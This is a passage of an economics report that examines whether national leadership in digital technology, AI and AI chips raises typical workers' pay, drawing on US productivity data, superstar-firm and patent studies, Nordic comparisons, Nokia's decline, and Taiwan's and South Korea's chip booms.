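Household incomes grew more than hourly pay. Between 1979 and 2019, average real income before taxes and means-tested benefits rose 43 percent for the middle three-fifths of households and 114 percent for the top fifth, according to Congressional Budget Office (CBO) text excerpted in *What Are the Trends in Household Income and Income Inequality from 1979-2019?* (2022). After taxes and benefits, the middle group's income rose by about 65 percent between 1979 and 2022 and the top fifth's by 144 percent, according to the Tax Foundation, which used later CBO data. The different end dates hardly affect the comparison for the middle group, because its income before taxes and benefits was stable from 2019 to 2022.

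The government therefore added substantially to the middle group's gains, both by lowering taxes and by spending more. CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) shows that average federal tax rates fell for every income group. Spending rose most for the poor, and much of it was on health care. Medicaid and a related programme for children were worth 9 percent of the poorest fifth's other income in 1979 and 48 percent in 2022. Some of that increase reflects more expensive treatment, and families can't use these benefits to pay rent.

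These figures also don't measure pay. CBO counts Social Security and Medicare as income before transfers, so an ageing population raises the total. A household's income also goes up when a second adult takes a job, even if no one's wage rises.

Even after taxes and transfers, the richest 1 percent's share of income rose from 7 percent in 1979 to 14 percent in 2022. EPI calculates that if the middle fifth's market income had grown as fast as the average, a non-elderly household in that group would have had $30,676 more in 2022. After taxes and transfers, the shortfall was still more than $19,000. Both figures assume that the economy would have grown just as much if income had been divided more equally.

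### Whether productivity growth still raises pay

If typical workers no longer gain from productivity growth, leading in a technology does little for them. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers compare pay to water in a bucket filled by a hose. If the hose leaks, productivity gains are not reaching workers' pay, and faster productivity growth may not help them. But if the leak is in the bucket, other forces are pulling pay down, and faster productivity growth still raises pay or at least slows its fall.

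Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, tested whether pay grew faster in periods when productivity did. Between 1973 and 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with an extra 0.7 to 1 point of growth in median pay. This suggests that productivity growth was pushing pay up while something else pushed it down.

They also tested whether technology itself was diverting income away from typical workers. If it was, the gap should have widened fastest when productivity was growing fastest, and they found little sign of that. The test could miss effects of technology on pay that appear many years later, but the result counts against the simplest version of the critics' case.

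EPI accepts much of this. It replied that productivity may well have been "trying" to boost wages, but that "all else" was not equal after the mid-1970s. The two sides disagree mainly about emphasis. Slower productivity growth was also part of the problem. *The American Worker* (2024), from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), notes that productivity grew more than 50 percent faster between 1950 and 1980 than it has since.

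The newer estimates are lower. For 1997 to 2019, Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers found that an extra point of productivity growth was associated with only about 0.3 points of median pay growth, and almost no pay growth for production workers. These results are imprecise because they rest on only twenty observations. If a technological lead added half a point a year to productivity growth for ten years, median pay would be 3.5 to 5 percent higher under the older estimate, but less than 2 percent higher under the newer one.

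### Superstar firms and the labour share

A leading firm can lower the labour share without cutting anyone's pay. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, use "superstar" for the most productive firms in an industry. These firms can charge well above their costs, so wages take up a smaller share of their income. When globalisation or better technology moves customers to them, the industry's labour share falls.

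Suppose an industry's ordinary firms pay 70 percent of their income in wages, and its one superstar firm pays 40 percent. At first the ordinary firms earn $80 million and the superstar earns $20 million, so workers receive $64 million, or 64 percent. Then online price comparison helps customers find the superstar. Its income grows to $78 million, while the ordinary firms' income shrinks to $52 million. Workers now receive about $68 million, or 52 percent of the industry's $130 million. Every firm pays the same share in wages as before, and total wages are higher, but owners receive about $26 million of the $30 million in growth.

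Autor and colleagues looked for this pattern in US census data from 1982 to 2012. In manufacturing, the labour share, which is payroll as a share of value added (sales minus the cost of materials), fell by about 16 percentage points. Business shifting among surviving firms accounted for 13 of those points, while the average surviving firm's labour share fell by only 3. The labour share also fell most in industries where the largest firms gained the most market share, and this link was almost twice as strong in high-technology industries.

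The evidence is weaker for non-manufacturing sectors, which employ most Americans. For these sectors, the census data allowed only a comparison of payroll with sales. Business shifted towards firms with low labour shares, but rising payrolls at smaller firms largely offset this. Over the period, the ratio of payroll to sales hardly changed in retail, wholesale and services, and it rose in finance.

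Autor and colleagues also considered four rival explanations:

- **Trade.** Manufacturing industries exposed to import competition lost jobs, but their labour shares fell no more than those of other manufacturers.
- **Cheaper machines.** Falling computer prices reduce the labour share only if firms replace workers so readily that they spend more on machines in total. Most studies find that they don't. Software that takes over whole tasks could still reduce it, so automation remains a plausible part of the story.
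- **Weak competition policy.** Europe's regulators were tougher on large firms, yet trends there were similar. The American industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and innovation, which is not what one would expect of lazy monopolies.
- **Weaker unions.** Labour shares fell in countries with very different unions and wage-setting rules.

The argument about competition is the least settled, because a firm can win its position with a better product and later use that position to keep rivals out. The data on competition end in 2012 and Nordhaus's data on innovators' profits end in 2001, so we can learn little from either study about the technology giants at their largest.

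Superstar firms help explain the table's 12-point gap between productivity and average pay. Weaker unions are a likelier explanation for the 32-point gap between average and median pay, since Farber and colleagues found that unions narrowed pay differences in the 1940s. Mishel and Bivens attribute 55 percent of the gap between productivity and median pay to excessive unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and globalisation. They add up effects estimated separately, so they may count some twice. Goldin and Katz put more weight on schooling, because the supply of graduates grew more slowly while employers' demand for them kept rising.

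### Who gained inside innovative firms

A patent gives its owner a legal monopoly, so patents are useful for studying how firms divide rent. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (*Who Profits from Patents?*, 2019) linked American patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and their workers. They compared firms whose first application the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose first application it initially rejected. The two groups had followed similar trends before the decision, so later differences probably came from the patent.

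Most patents made no detectable difference. Those in the most valuable fifth raised a firm's combined profits and wages by about $12,400 per worker a year. About $3,700 of that went to workers' earnings, or roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar.

The firms divided that money unevenly. People who already worked there when the firm applied gained about $7,800 a year, or 11 percent, and those gains went mostly to the better-paid half. Men's earnings rose more clearly than women's. The firms hired more people but did not raise starting pay. Kline and colleagues think firms were paying to keep staff who were hard to replace, since losing one cost about as much as a new worker earns in a year.

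The typical firm in the study had only 17 employees, so the 30-cent figure may not apply to Google or Apple. Unlike the unionised car workers of the 1940s, these employees gained because they were individually valuable to the firm, an advantage cleaners and warehouse workers rarely have.

### Who gained nearby

Most people in a technology hub work outside the technology industry, so local spending matters more to them than patent profits. Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied 11 million workers in 320 American metropolitan areas. He estimated that each new high-tech job eventually brings five other jobs to the area, two for professionals such as lawyers and three for workers such as waiters (Brookings, 2012). Engineers earn a lot and spend much of it locally, and their employers use local suppliers.

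Those five jobs are a gain for the city but not necessarily for the country. If a hairdresser moves from Cleveland to Seattle, the job count rises in Seattle and falls in Cleveland.

Neil Lee and Stephen Clarke found a much smaller effect in Britain between 2009 and 2015. In *Do low-skilled workers gain from high-tech employment growth?*, they estimate that ten new high-tech jobs created about seven local service jobs, around six of which went to less-skilled workers. But the average pay of low-skilled workers fell, and high housing costs reduced their incomes further, according to CityLab (2019).

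A fall in average pay can make the harm look worse than it is. If nine cleaners earn £11 an hour and a tenth person finds work at £9, average pay drops to £10.80, although no employer has cut anyone's wage and one more person has a job. Rising rents, however, take money from the nine who were already working.

In *Is there trickle-down from tech?*, Lee and Rodríguez-Pose (2016) examined 295 American metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2011. They found that high-tech industries had no real effect on poverty, but they did find higher wages for workers without degrees. Both can be true because many poor households have nobody in work. The gains from a technology hub seem to reach people with jobs nearby and largely miss the poorest, while tenants lose part of their gains to landlords.

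### Countries that did not lead

The labour share also fell in most countries that bought their software from America. Autor and colleagues show a general decline across 12 rich countries, though the American fall was especially marked after 2000. Other research they cite found a decline between 1991 and 2014 in 29 large economies. If digital leadership had caused the fall, the share should have held up in countries that didn't lead. Using the technology, or something else these countries had in common, is a more likely cause.

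The United States did worse on typical pay, however, than some followers. British output per hour rose 82 percent between 1981 and 2007 and then stagnated until 2019, so over the whole period it grew about as fast as American output per hour. Teichgräber and Van Reenen found that British employees' average pay and benefits kept pace with productivity, while the median wage fell behind by about 25 percentage points. That still implies that the median wage rose more than 40 percent, compared with about 15 percent in the United States. The British median wage excludes the self-employed, however, who did much worse than employees.

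Productivity growth in the United States exceeded Canada's by much more than growth in typical pay did. In the mid-1980s Canadian businesses produced only 5 percent less per hour than American ones, but by 2016 the difference was 26 percent. According to Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, productivity grew about 74 percent in the United States and 53 percent in Canada between 1976 and 2019, while median pay including benefits grew about 29 percent in the United States and 24 percent in Canada. The Canadian data on hours are poor, so the 5-point difference in pay growth is uncertain, but it is clearly much smaller than the 21-point difference in productivity growth.

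This weakens the claim that leading benefits ordinary workers, but it doesn't show that leading hurt them. Without Silicon Valley, American productivity would probably have grown more slowly, and the link between productivity and pay suggests that median pay would have too. Britain and Canada also used technology that American firms had developed. The comparison rules out the idea that digital technology by itself forced typical pay so far behind productivity, since both countries adopted it with smaller gaps.

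### Whether wider sharing would have weakened the lead

American workers shared in the digital boom for a few years. According to Mishel and Bivens, median pay and benefits grew 0.07 percent a year between 1979 and 1995, then 1.09 percent a year between 1995 and 2000. Productivity growth had sped up, and unemployment fell to about 4 percent, so employers had to compete for staff. Households also gained from free services such as search and online maps, which income statistics largely miss. American technology companies kept their world lead throughout.

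It is harder to say whether they needed the low taxes and weak unions of the period. Lower taxes may have encouraged some founders and investors. But the economy as a whole did not grow faster after the country began sharing its gains less broadly. Output per hour after depreciation rose 118 percent in the 31 years to 1979 and 60 percent in the next 40 years.

Sharing the opportunity to invent more widely might have strengthened the lead. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked the patent and tax records of 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Large gaps remained among children with similar early maths scores, so differences in ability explained only part of this.

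Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were also more likely to invent, and tended to do so in the same fields as their neighbours. Girls followed the example of local female inventors but not male ones. Bell and colleagues credit role models and contacts, because good schools alone would not produce such specific patterns.

They calculate that if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families, the United States would have four times as many inventors. That is an upper limit, since many of the new inventors would pursue the same ideas and no known policy could close the whole gap. Closing even a small part of the gap would add substantially to the country's research workforce. It would do little for the pay of nurses or drivers, though their children would have a better chance of becoming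 inventors.

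## The Nordic countries: wide sharing and the question of who innovates

Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden are rich and share their income unusually widely. Admirers often ask why the United States doesn't copy them. In *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2012) suggested that the Nordic countries may be able to share so widely because the United States does not. The published version, *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (2017), sets out the most direct theory of a conflict between leading in innovation and sharing income widely.

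### "Cutthroat" leaders and "cuddly" followers

In the model, everyone is both a worker and an entrepreneur trying to invent something. Extra effort makes success more likely, but nobody else can see who made the effort. People don't try hard if they are paid the same whether they succeed or fail, so a country that wants effort must pay successful entrepreneurs much more than failed ones, which exposes everyone to risk. Each country's government therefore chooses between "cutthroat" rewards, with a large income gap and more inventions, and "cuddly" rewards, with equal incomes and fewer inventions.

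The most advanced country's technology is the frontier, and all the others can learn from it. A follower that chooses cuddly rewards falls behind at first, but the further behind it is, the more it can copy. Eventually it grows as fast as the leader, though its income stays lower. If the leader also chose cuddly rewards, the frontier would advance more slowly and every country's growth would fall.

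Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with numbers based partly on American data. About 9 percent of entrepreneurs succeed, and under cutthroat rewards they receive 2.95 times the income of those who fail. The leader's economy grows 2.1 percent a year, but growth would drop to about 1.7 percent if it switched to cuddly rewards. A follower with cuddly rewards ends up with about 68 percent of the leader's income.

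The follower may still be better off, because people dislike risk. With these numbers, the risk and effort in the leading country are as bad for its people as losing about 11 percent of their income. A country that starts level with the leader and turns cuddly escapes this loss at once, while its income falls behind gradually. After about 35 years, its income is more than 11 percent below the leader's, and from then on its people are worse off than the leader's. The follower still comes out ahead overall because the model gives less weight to later generations, partly since they will be richer anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this result only for followers that start close to the leader.

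The same calculation explains why the leader doesn't switch. Switching would make its people safer immediately but poorer than they would otherwise have been, and the gap would grow every year. Acemoglu and colleagues discount the welfare of later generations by 1 percent a year. At that rate the leader would lose slightly by switching, but at 2 percent it would gain too. So the claim that the United States would lose by becoming cuddly depends heavily on how much Americans care about the distant future.

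Politics can decide which country leads. Suppose two countries start level, and a strong labour movement in one of them rules out very unequal rewards. The other country then has to choose very unequal rewards if the frontier is to keep advancing quickly. The first country gets both equality and growth, and in effect shifts its labour conflict to the other. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Scandinavia's unions and social democratic parties may have had this effect.

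### What the model assumes

The model assumes that people innovate mainly for money. Linus Torvalds began writing the Linux operating system as a student in Helsinki and gave it away, and it now runs most of the world's servers. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that many important innovations happen without large rewards. They also accept that a safety net could encourage people to start companies, since they would lose less if they failed.

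Another assumption is that only the most advanced country moves the frontier. The result still holds if other countries contribute a little, but not if inventions from less advanced countries matter as much as the leader's.

The 68 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Acemoglu and colleagues inferred, rather than measured, how much less people invent when rewards are equal. They used the incomes of 20 rich countries relative to the United States between 1970 and 2005, and assumed that all 20 had cuddly rewards. If Danes earn less than Americans because they take longer holidays, the calculation attributes the difference to less innovation.

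Their main real-world example is the drug industry. Most rich countries control drug prices, while Americans pay more, which provides much of the profit from new drugs. American drug companies spent 21.8 percent of their sales on research in 2006, compared with 11.1 percent for Swedish companies. But British companies spent 23.1 percent, although Britain also holds prices down. High American prices reward inventors wherever they live, and Denmark's Novo Nordisk earns much of its revenue from American patients. The example shows that high prices help pay for innovation, but not that inventors need to live in an unequal country.

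Even if the model is right, it justifies less inequality than its labels suggest. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the leading country needs large rewards for successful innovators, but not more inequality overall or a weak safety net. A country could let its founders become very rich and still pay its nurses well. Nothing in the model, then, required American median pay to fall so far behind productivity after 1973.

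### Whether the Nordic countries innovate less

In *Are the Nordic Countries Really Less Innovative Than the US?*, Maliranta, Määttänen and Vihriälä, economists from the Finnish research institute ETLA, challenged the claim that Nordic countries leave innovation to other countries. They objected to measuring innovation by US patents, since American companies naturally file more patents at home. They instead counted "triadic" patents, which protect the same invention in the United States, the European Union and Japan.

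| Measure, 2007–08 | United States | Sweden | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triadic patents per million people | 48.7 | 88.3 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| Business research spending, share of GDP | 2.01% | 2.78% | 1.91% | 2.77% |
| Researchers per 1,000 workers | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| Output per hour, whole economy (US = 100) | 100 | 83 | 76 | 80 |
| Output per hour, manufacturing without IT industries (US = 100) | 100 | 93 | 62 | 113 |

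These figures are nearly the opposite of what the model predicts. The Nordic countries did plenty of research and patenting for their size, yet produced less per hour than the United States. Much of the American advantage was in finance and business services, where firms may have gained more from using computers well than from inventing anything.

The comparison is old, and the United States has since caught up in research spending. Around 2011, this spending totaled 3.78 percent of GDP in Finland, 3.37 percent in Sweden and 2.77 percent in the United States, according to ITIF, an American technology think tank. By 2023, the American share was about 3.4 percent, above Finland's and close to Sweden's, according to the OECD.

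Sweden, with fewer than 11 million people, also has a strong record in new technology companies, including Spotify and the payments company Klarna, but none approaches the size of Google or Amazon. Counting companies or patents gives a minor success the same weight as a huge one, and patent counts also miss most software, including Linux. Research spending measures effort rather than results. According to the *European Innovation Scoreboard 2026*, a review by the patent firm Dehns, Norway's researchers collaborate widely but produce comparatively few patents and other intellectual property.

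Figures per person are the right way to test whether sharing discourages invention, but they don't show which countries contribute most to new technology worldwide. The rates in the table imply about 800 triadic patents for Sweden and 15,000 for the United States. The Nordic countries could be as inventive per person as the United States and still depend on it for most new technology, because they are small.

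Innovation seems to make some people rich. Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues found that when American states produced more patents, the top 1 percent's share of income rose, but broader inequality did not. Aghion and Akcigit also worked with Finnish economists on patents and pay in Finland between 1988 and 2012. Inventors received about 8 percent of the extra income that firms and their staff gained from an invention, while the firms' owners received 44 percent and blue-collar workers 26 percent. In the American patent study by Kline and colleagues, the workers' gains went mostly to better-paid staff. Finnish wage bargaining may explain some of the difference, although the two studies used different methods.

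### Equal pay and rich owners

Nordic countries spread economic gains largely through industry-wide wage bargaining, along with public services and taxes. *The Nordic Model Invents The Goods*, from the left-wing American think tank People's Policy Project, argues that these countries' equality and innovation are linked. In the early 1950s, the Swedish union economists Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner worked out one way the two could go together.

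Suppose one laundry can afford wages of 150 kronor an hour and a more efficient one can afford 250. If each negotiates its own wage, both may survive. If every laundry has to pay 200, the first must modernise or close, while the second keeps an extra 50 kronor an hour to expand. The policy pushes workers and customers towards the best firms, and the government helps people who lose their jobs to find new ones. But workers at the best firms earn less than they could win for themselves, so the owners keep more of the surplus.

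Nordic owners have often done well. Maliranta and colleagues note that Nordic countries tax income from capital at flat rates, and that Sweden abolished its wealth and inheritance taxes. Sweden has more billionaires per person than the United States on *Forbes* magazine's lists, though many inherited their money. The word "cuddly" therefore fits Sweden's treatment of employees much better than its treatment of successful entrepreneurs. Sweden appears to have kept the rewards that a leader needs under the model while holding down pay differences among everyone else.

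Typical workers have not always gained. Real wages in Sweden hardly grew between 1980 and 1995, because prices rose almost as fast as pay. Unions and employers then agreed to let export industries set the pace for wage increases, and average real wages rose by more than half between 1995 and 2019. The American median wage grew far less over a similar period, and Sweden remained one of Europe's strongest innovators.

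### Nokia and the risk of a narrow lead

Finland led the world in mobile phones for about a decade. Nokia overtook the American company Motorola in 1998 to become the largest phone maker. ETLA researchers estimated that in 2000 Nokia produced about 4 percent of Finland's GDP and a fifth of its exports. It paid for about a third of the country's research while employing about 1 percent of its workers. From 1998 to 2007, Nokia accounted for roughly a quarter of Finland's economic growth, so the lead in phones raised national income.

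Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and Google released the rival Android system a year later. Nokia still made good hardware, but its software was hard to use and to write apps for. In 2014 it sold its phone business to Microsoft, which soon closed most of it. By 2015 Finland's output was still about 5 percent below its 2008 level, while Sweden's was more than 10 percent above. Nokia's decline was only part of the reason. Demand for paper also fell, trade with Russia shrank, and Finland could not devalue its currency because it used the euro.

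Equality is hard to blame for Nokia's defeat, since high taxes and strong unions had not prevented its rise and it lost mainly because of its software. The more important lesson is that a country that collects a large rent from one company can lose that rent within a few years, along with the taxes and research that came with it. Finland's research spending fell to about 2.7 percent of GDP by 2016. A country that depended on one leading AI laboratory would run the same risk if customers could switch to a better model even faster than they switched phones.

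Unemployment benefits and public services cushioned the losses during Finland's slump, so household income inequality did not rise. Nokia also gave departing staff retraining and grants to start companies, and former employees founded hundreds of them. Wide sharing protected families when Finland lost its lead, but it did not replace the lost income. It was also expensive, and government debt roughly doubled as a share of GDP between 2008 and 2015.

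### AI use without AI leadership

None of the Nordic countries builds models that compete with the best American ones, but Norway is among the leaders in using AI. In Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026, 48.6 percent of working-age Norwegians had used generative AI, the third-highest share in the world. In the second quarter, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Ireland and France were the top four, according to Nam's *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026), and 凤凰网 reported that Norway was close to 50 percent, compared with 33 percent in the United States.

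But wide sharing does not guarantee wide use. In the first quarter, Sweden ranked 17th in use at 36.1 percent, and Denmark, at 31.2 percent, was just behind the United States. Finland was also slightly behind the United States in late 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Such small differences mean little. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft even gives some countries a regional average because it lacks enough data.

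Surveys show higher use. Statistics Norway found that 69 percent of people aged 16 to 79 had used generative AI in the previous three months, up from 54 percent a year earlier, according to NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026). Nearly half of Norwegian firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI, up from three in ten the year before, according to Digi.no's *SSB*. Among large firms, the share was eight in ten.

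Denmark offers the best evidence on whether this use raises pay, because researchers there can link surveys to official records of earnings and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. They compared how earnings changed for chatbot users and similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

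Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent after two years. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and for occupations where employers can easily adjust individual pay. An earlier version, *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025), reported that users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. That is just over an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week, so the gains available to share were small.

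Work changed more than pay. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used them and 7 percent used them daily. Where employers encouraged use and provided tools and training, 93 percent had used them, 28 percent used them daily, and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. In workplaces with such initiatives, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Most users spent the time they saved on other work.

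Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', although they were too few to raise the average. Some of them might have moved to better jobs even without using chatbots.

The Danish study can't settle who gains from AI. If chatbots reduced demand for all office clerks, users and non-users would both lose, and comparing them would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard did find falling employment among young workers in the exposed occupations, but the fall was no worse at firms that had adopted chatbots. They had no company accounts after 2022, so they could not check whether owners had gained instead. The pay records end in December 2024, and the use of AI agents has grown since then. Microsoft counted 83,000 accepted code changes made with agents on its GitHub platform in May 2025 and 2.3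 million in March 2026. Agents that can carry out a whole task may affect pay much more than the chatbots in the study did.

### Whether every country could follow

Acemoglu and colleagues open their paper with the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that the progress of an egalitarian society that borrowed its knowledge was "essentially parasitical". In their model, growth would slow if every country were a follower. But Norway's choice barely affects the technological frontier, and the United States and China are already racing for their own reasons. Followers also pay for what they use. Norway has the highest share of people who pay for AI services, according to Digi.no's *Nordmenn har stor betalingsvilje for KI-tjenester* (2026). Those subscriptions help fund the leaders' research, though the profits and most of the tax on them go abroad.

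Access is a more serious problem. In the economic model, knowledge spreads and followers keep what they learn. A French car factory that had copied Ford's assembly line could keep using it whatever Ford did next, but a Danish hospital that subscribes to an American AI model can lose access to it if the company raises its price, reserves its best models for customers at home, or has to obey a new export rule.

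Drug companies accept low prices in Europe partly because one more pill costs them very little to make. AI companies have less reason to accept low prices when computing power is scarce, because each answer they sell to a Dane uses chips that could serve an American who might pay more. Countries that don't lead in AI can fall back on models that anyone can download, as long as they have enough computing power of their own and laboratories keep releasing such models.

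A follower would also have some bargaining power if it supplied something the leader needs. The United States has no large maker of mobile network equipment and buys much of what it needs from Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia.

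## Taiwan and South Korea: who gained from leading in AI chips

Taiwan and South Korea make much of the hardware behind the AI boom, though neither builds models that rival the best American ones. Besides TSMC's chips, Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's AI servers, according to Storey, an analyst writing for Australia's Lowy Institute. South Korea's SK Hynix supplies most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to The Next Web's *South Korea plans a ‘future response fund’* (2026). Most of the customers are foreign, and by 2026 the money they brought in was large enough to show up in both countries' growth, taxes and pay.

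### Taiwan's growth and its pay

Taiwan's economy grew 8.76 percent in 2025, according to Cedar News' *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth projection to 13.28% on strong AI demand* (2026). It grew 15.44 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026 and 14.39 percent in the third quarter, according to 黃 (2026), *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*. Taiwan's statisticians had raised the 2025 and first-quarter figures from early estimates of 8.63 and 13.69 percent, which appeared in The Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper. The government expects growth of 13.28 percent for the whole of 2026, the fastest in almost 48 years.

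Taiwan has pulled ahead of its neighbours. Its output per person overtook South Korea's in 2025, a year when China's economy grew 5.0 percent. Pay in Taiwan has grown much more slowly than output.

| Growth after inflation | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 8.8% | 14.4% |
| Average pay, with bonuses | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Median pay | 1.1% (with bonuses) | about 1.4% (regular pay only) |

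The official 2025 pay figures, reported in SETN's *台灣薪資兩樣情！平均年薪衝80.6萬創新高 近7成勞工「領不到」*, cover full-time Taiwanese employees. In the official 2026 figures, reported in Newtalk's *受僱員工前9月月薪成長2.93% 創26年同期次高* (2026), the average covers all employees, but the median covers only full-time Taiwanese employees.

Average pay rose faster in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of any of the previous ten years, so the boom has probably helped workers a little. But over the six years to 2025, median pay rose by a total of 1.96 percent after inflation, less than a quarter of the economy's growth in 2025 alone.

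Bonuses explain much of the difference between average and typical pay. Among full-time Taiwanese employees in 2026, regular monthly pay, before adjusting for inflation, rose slightly faster at the median (3.36 percent) than on average (3.21 percent). Average pay including bonuses and overtime rose 4.54 percent. Bonuses and other irregular pay reached a record 21.1 percent of labour costs in 2025, and 潘 (2026) reports in *114年員工人均總報酬88.3萬 非經常性薪資比重創高* that officials credited high-tech companies for the increase.

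Some accounts exaggerate the pay gap between Taiwan's chip workers and other workers. Official figures reported by Focus Taiwan put average earnings in the electronic components industry, which includes chips, at NT$1.24 million for the first 11 months of 2025, less than twice the average for all industries. The Herald Business had put the gap between semiconductor workers and the average Taiwanese worker at more than fifty to one. Critics also point out that about 70 percent of employees earn less than the average regular wage, a record for the time of year. But among full-time Taiwanese employees, this share has fallen for two years in a row, according to the statistics agency.

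### Why Taiwan's gains stay narrow

The chip industry accounts for more than a fifth of Taiwan's GDP but employs only about 300,000 of its 12 million workers, or about one in forty, according to The Herald Business's interview with Wu Da-ren, an economist at National Central University.

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers, and 25 of them make chips and earn twice as much as everyone else. Chips account for a fifth of the country's output. If chip output and chip workers' pay both rise by half and nothing else changes, the economy grows 10 percent and average pay rises 2.4 percent, but median pay does not rise. Taiwan's figures are similar, except that median pay there has risen slightly.

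The gains could still spread if chip companies competed with other employers for staff, or if their workers spent more in local shops. There is some sign of this. Household spending grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Academia Sinica (2026), Taiwan's national research academy, says record share prices made people more willing to spend. But spending abroad grew about three times as fast as spending at home. Output grew only 1.49 percent in hotels and restaurants, compared with 21.39 percent in manufacturing. Median pay in hotels and restaurants rose 0.63 percent in 2025, but fell about 1 percent after adjusting for inflation.

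Nurses' real pay may have fallen too. The legislator Lee Kun-cheng said in December 2026 that real pay had fallen in health care and hospitality and among workers in their forties, according to SETN's *近68%受雇者薪水低於平均！李坤城揭中產薪資停滯 籲公布實質購買力*. The head of the statistics agency promised to look into publishing changes in real pay for each income group.

Exporters outside technology have had a much harder time. Storey reports that Taiwan's exports, excluding chips and AI servers, have fallen 40 percent since 2022. Makers of machinery, metals and chemicals face fierce Chinese competition and struggle to match the wages technology companies offer. American tariffs have also hurt them. In Taichung, once a centre of the machine tool industry, many companies have closed and others have put day labourers on unpaid leave, according to *Silicon riches, salary struggles*, a New York Times report reprinted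 in The Star.

This partly resembles Dutch disease, in which one export boom squeezes other exporters. Chipmakers do compete with other exporters for workers, but Dutch disease also strengthens the currency, whereas Taiwan's has stayed weak and the government has intervened to support it. Chinese competition and tariffs would have hurt a machine-tool maker even without TSMC, so the chip boom probably explains only part of the decline.

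Housing costs take away some of what workers gain. The median home in Taipei costs 15.4 times the median income, compared with 14.4 times in Hong Kong and 13.9 in Seoul. Housing in Taipei was already very expensive before the AI boom, but workers who rent there are unlikely to benefit if chip profits flow into property.

Owning shares is the most direct way for outsiders to benefit. TSMC makes up more than 40 percent of Taiwan's main share index, so anyone with a fund that tracks the index owns part of the company. Yet Wu says that most workers cannot afford to save and invest. Bloomberg's *Taiwan’s AI Boom Is Minting Millionaires, Stoking Inequality* (2026) reported that the bank UBS expects Taiwan to have the world's biggest increase in millionaires by 2028.

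### The central bank's warning and its reply to critics

On 5 June 2026 Taiwan's central bank warned of a "K-shaped" economy, in which some groups rise while others stall or fall. It said that headline indicators could mislead its decisions and that interest rates alone could not deal with the problem, according to CNA's *央行：AI熱潮引發K型經濟 3面向影響令利率工具受限* (2026). A rate high enough to slow a chip company growing by a fifth a year could bankrupt a machine-tool maker that has already lost half its orders.

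Two weeks later the bank denied that Taiwan had Dutch disease, arguing that the growth came from innovation rather than a boom in a single commodity. But it still listed sharper economic swings, the crowding out of resources and a worse distribution of income as risks, according to PulseAugur's *Taiwan's AI boom drives economic growth but raises concerns over concentration risks* (2026). The bank's argument is weak because Corden and Neary's model also covers technology booms.

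The central bank also said that exports from traditional industries were recovering, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's central bank downplays unbalanced economic growth fears* (2026) reported. Academia Sinica likewise found that exports of basic metals, plastics, rubber and chemicals began growing again in the first half of 2026 after shrinking in 2025. The president of the Bank of Taiwan, a state-owned lender, expected a trade agreement with the United States to help these industries further, according to Taiwan News. But exports that have fallen 40 percent must rise 67 percent to return to their earlier level, so a few months of growth don't show that older industries have adapted.

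The statistics agency says raises from employers and yearly increases in the minimum wage have spread some of the gains. Wu says the government also collects more income tax from electronics workers and spends part of it on poorer households. The government offers housing support of NT$5,000 to NT$10,000 a month and plans monthly payments for every child. These sums are substantial for a family on the median wage, and none of these measures has visibly weakened Taiwan's lead in chips.

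Taiwan has not tried anything that would seriously test whether sharing the gains weakens its lead in AI chips, such as a special tax on TSMC. Wu opposes forcing chip companies to hand over profits, because they bore heavy losses in bad years without public help. He does not object to the government collecting ordinary corporate and income taxes and spending them on welfare.

### Samsung's bonuses and the tax windfall

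South Korea leads in memory chips, and the AI boom has raised its chipmakers' profits far more than the country's output. The economy grew only 3.6 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported that the combined operating profit of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix would rise from roughly 90 trillion won in 2025 to more than 600 trillion won (about $430 billion) in 2026. Higher chip prices probably explain much of the difference. Real GDP measures how much a country produces, so it hardly changes if a memory chip sells for three times as much, even though the country can buy far more with the extra revenue.

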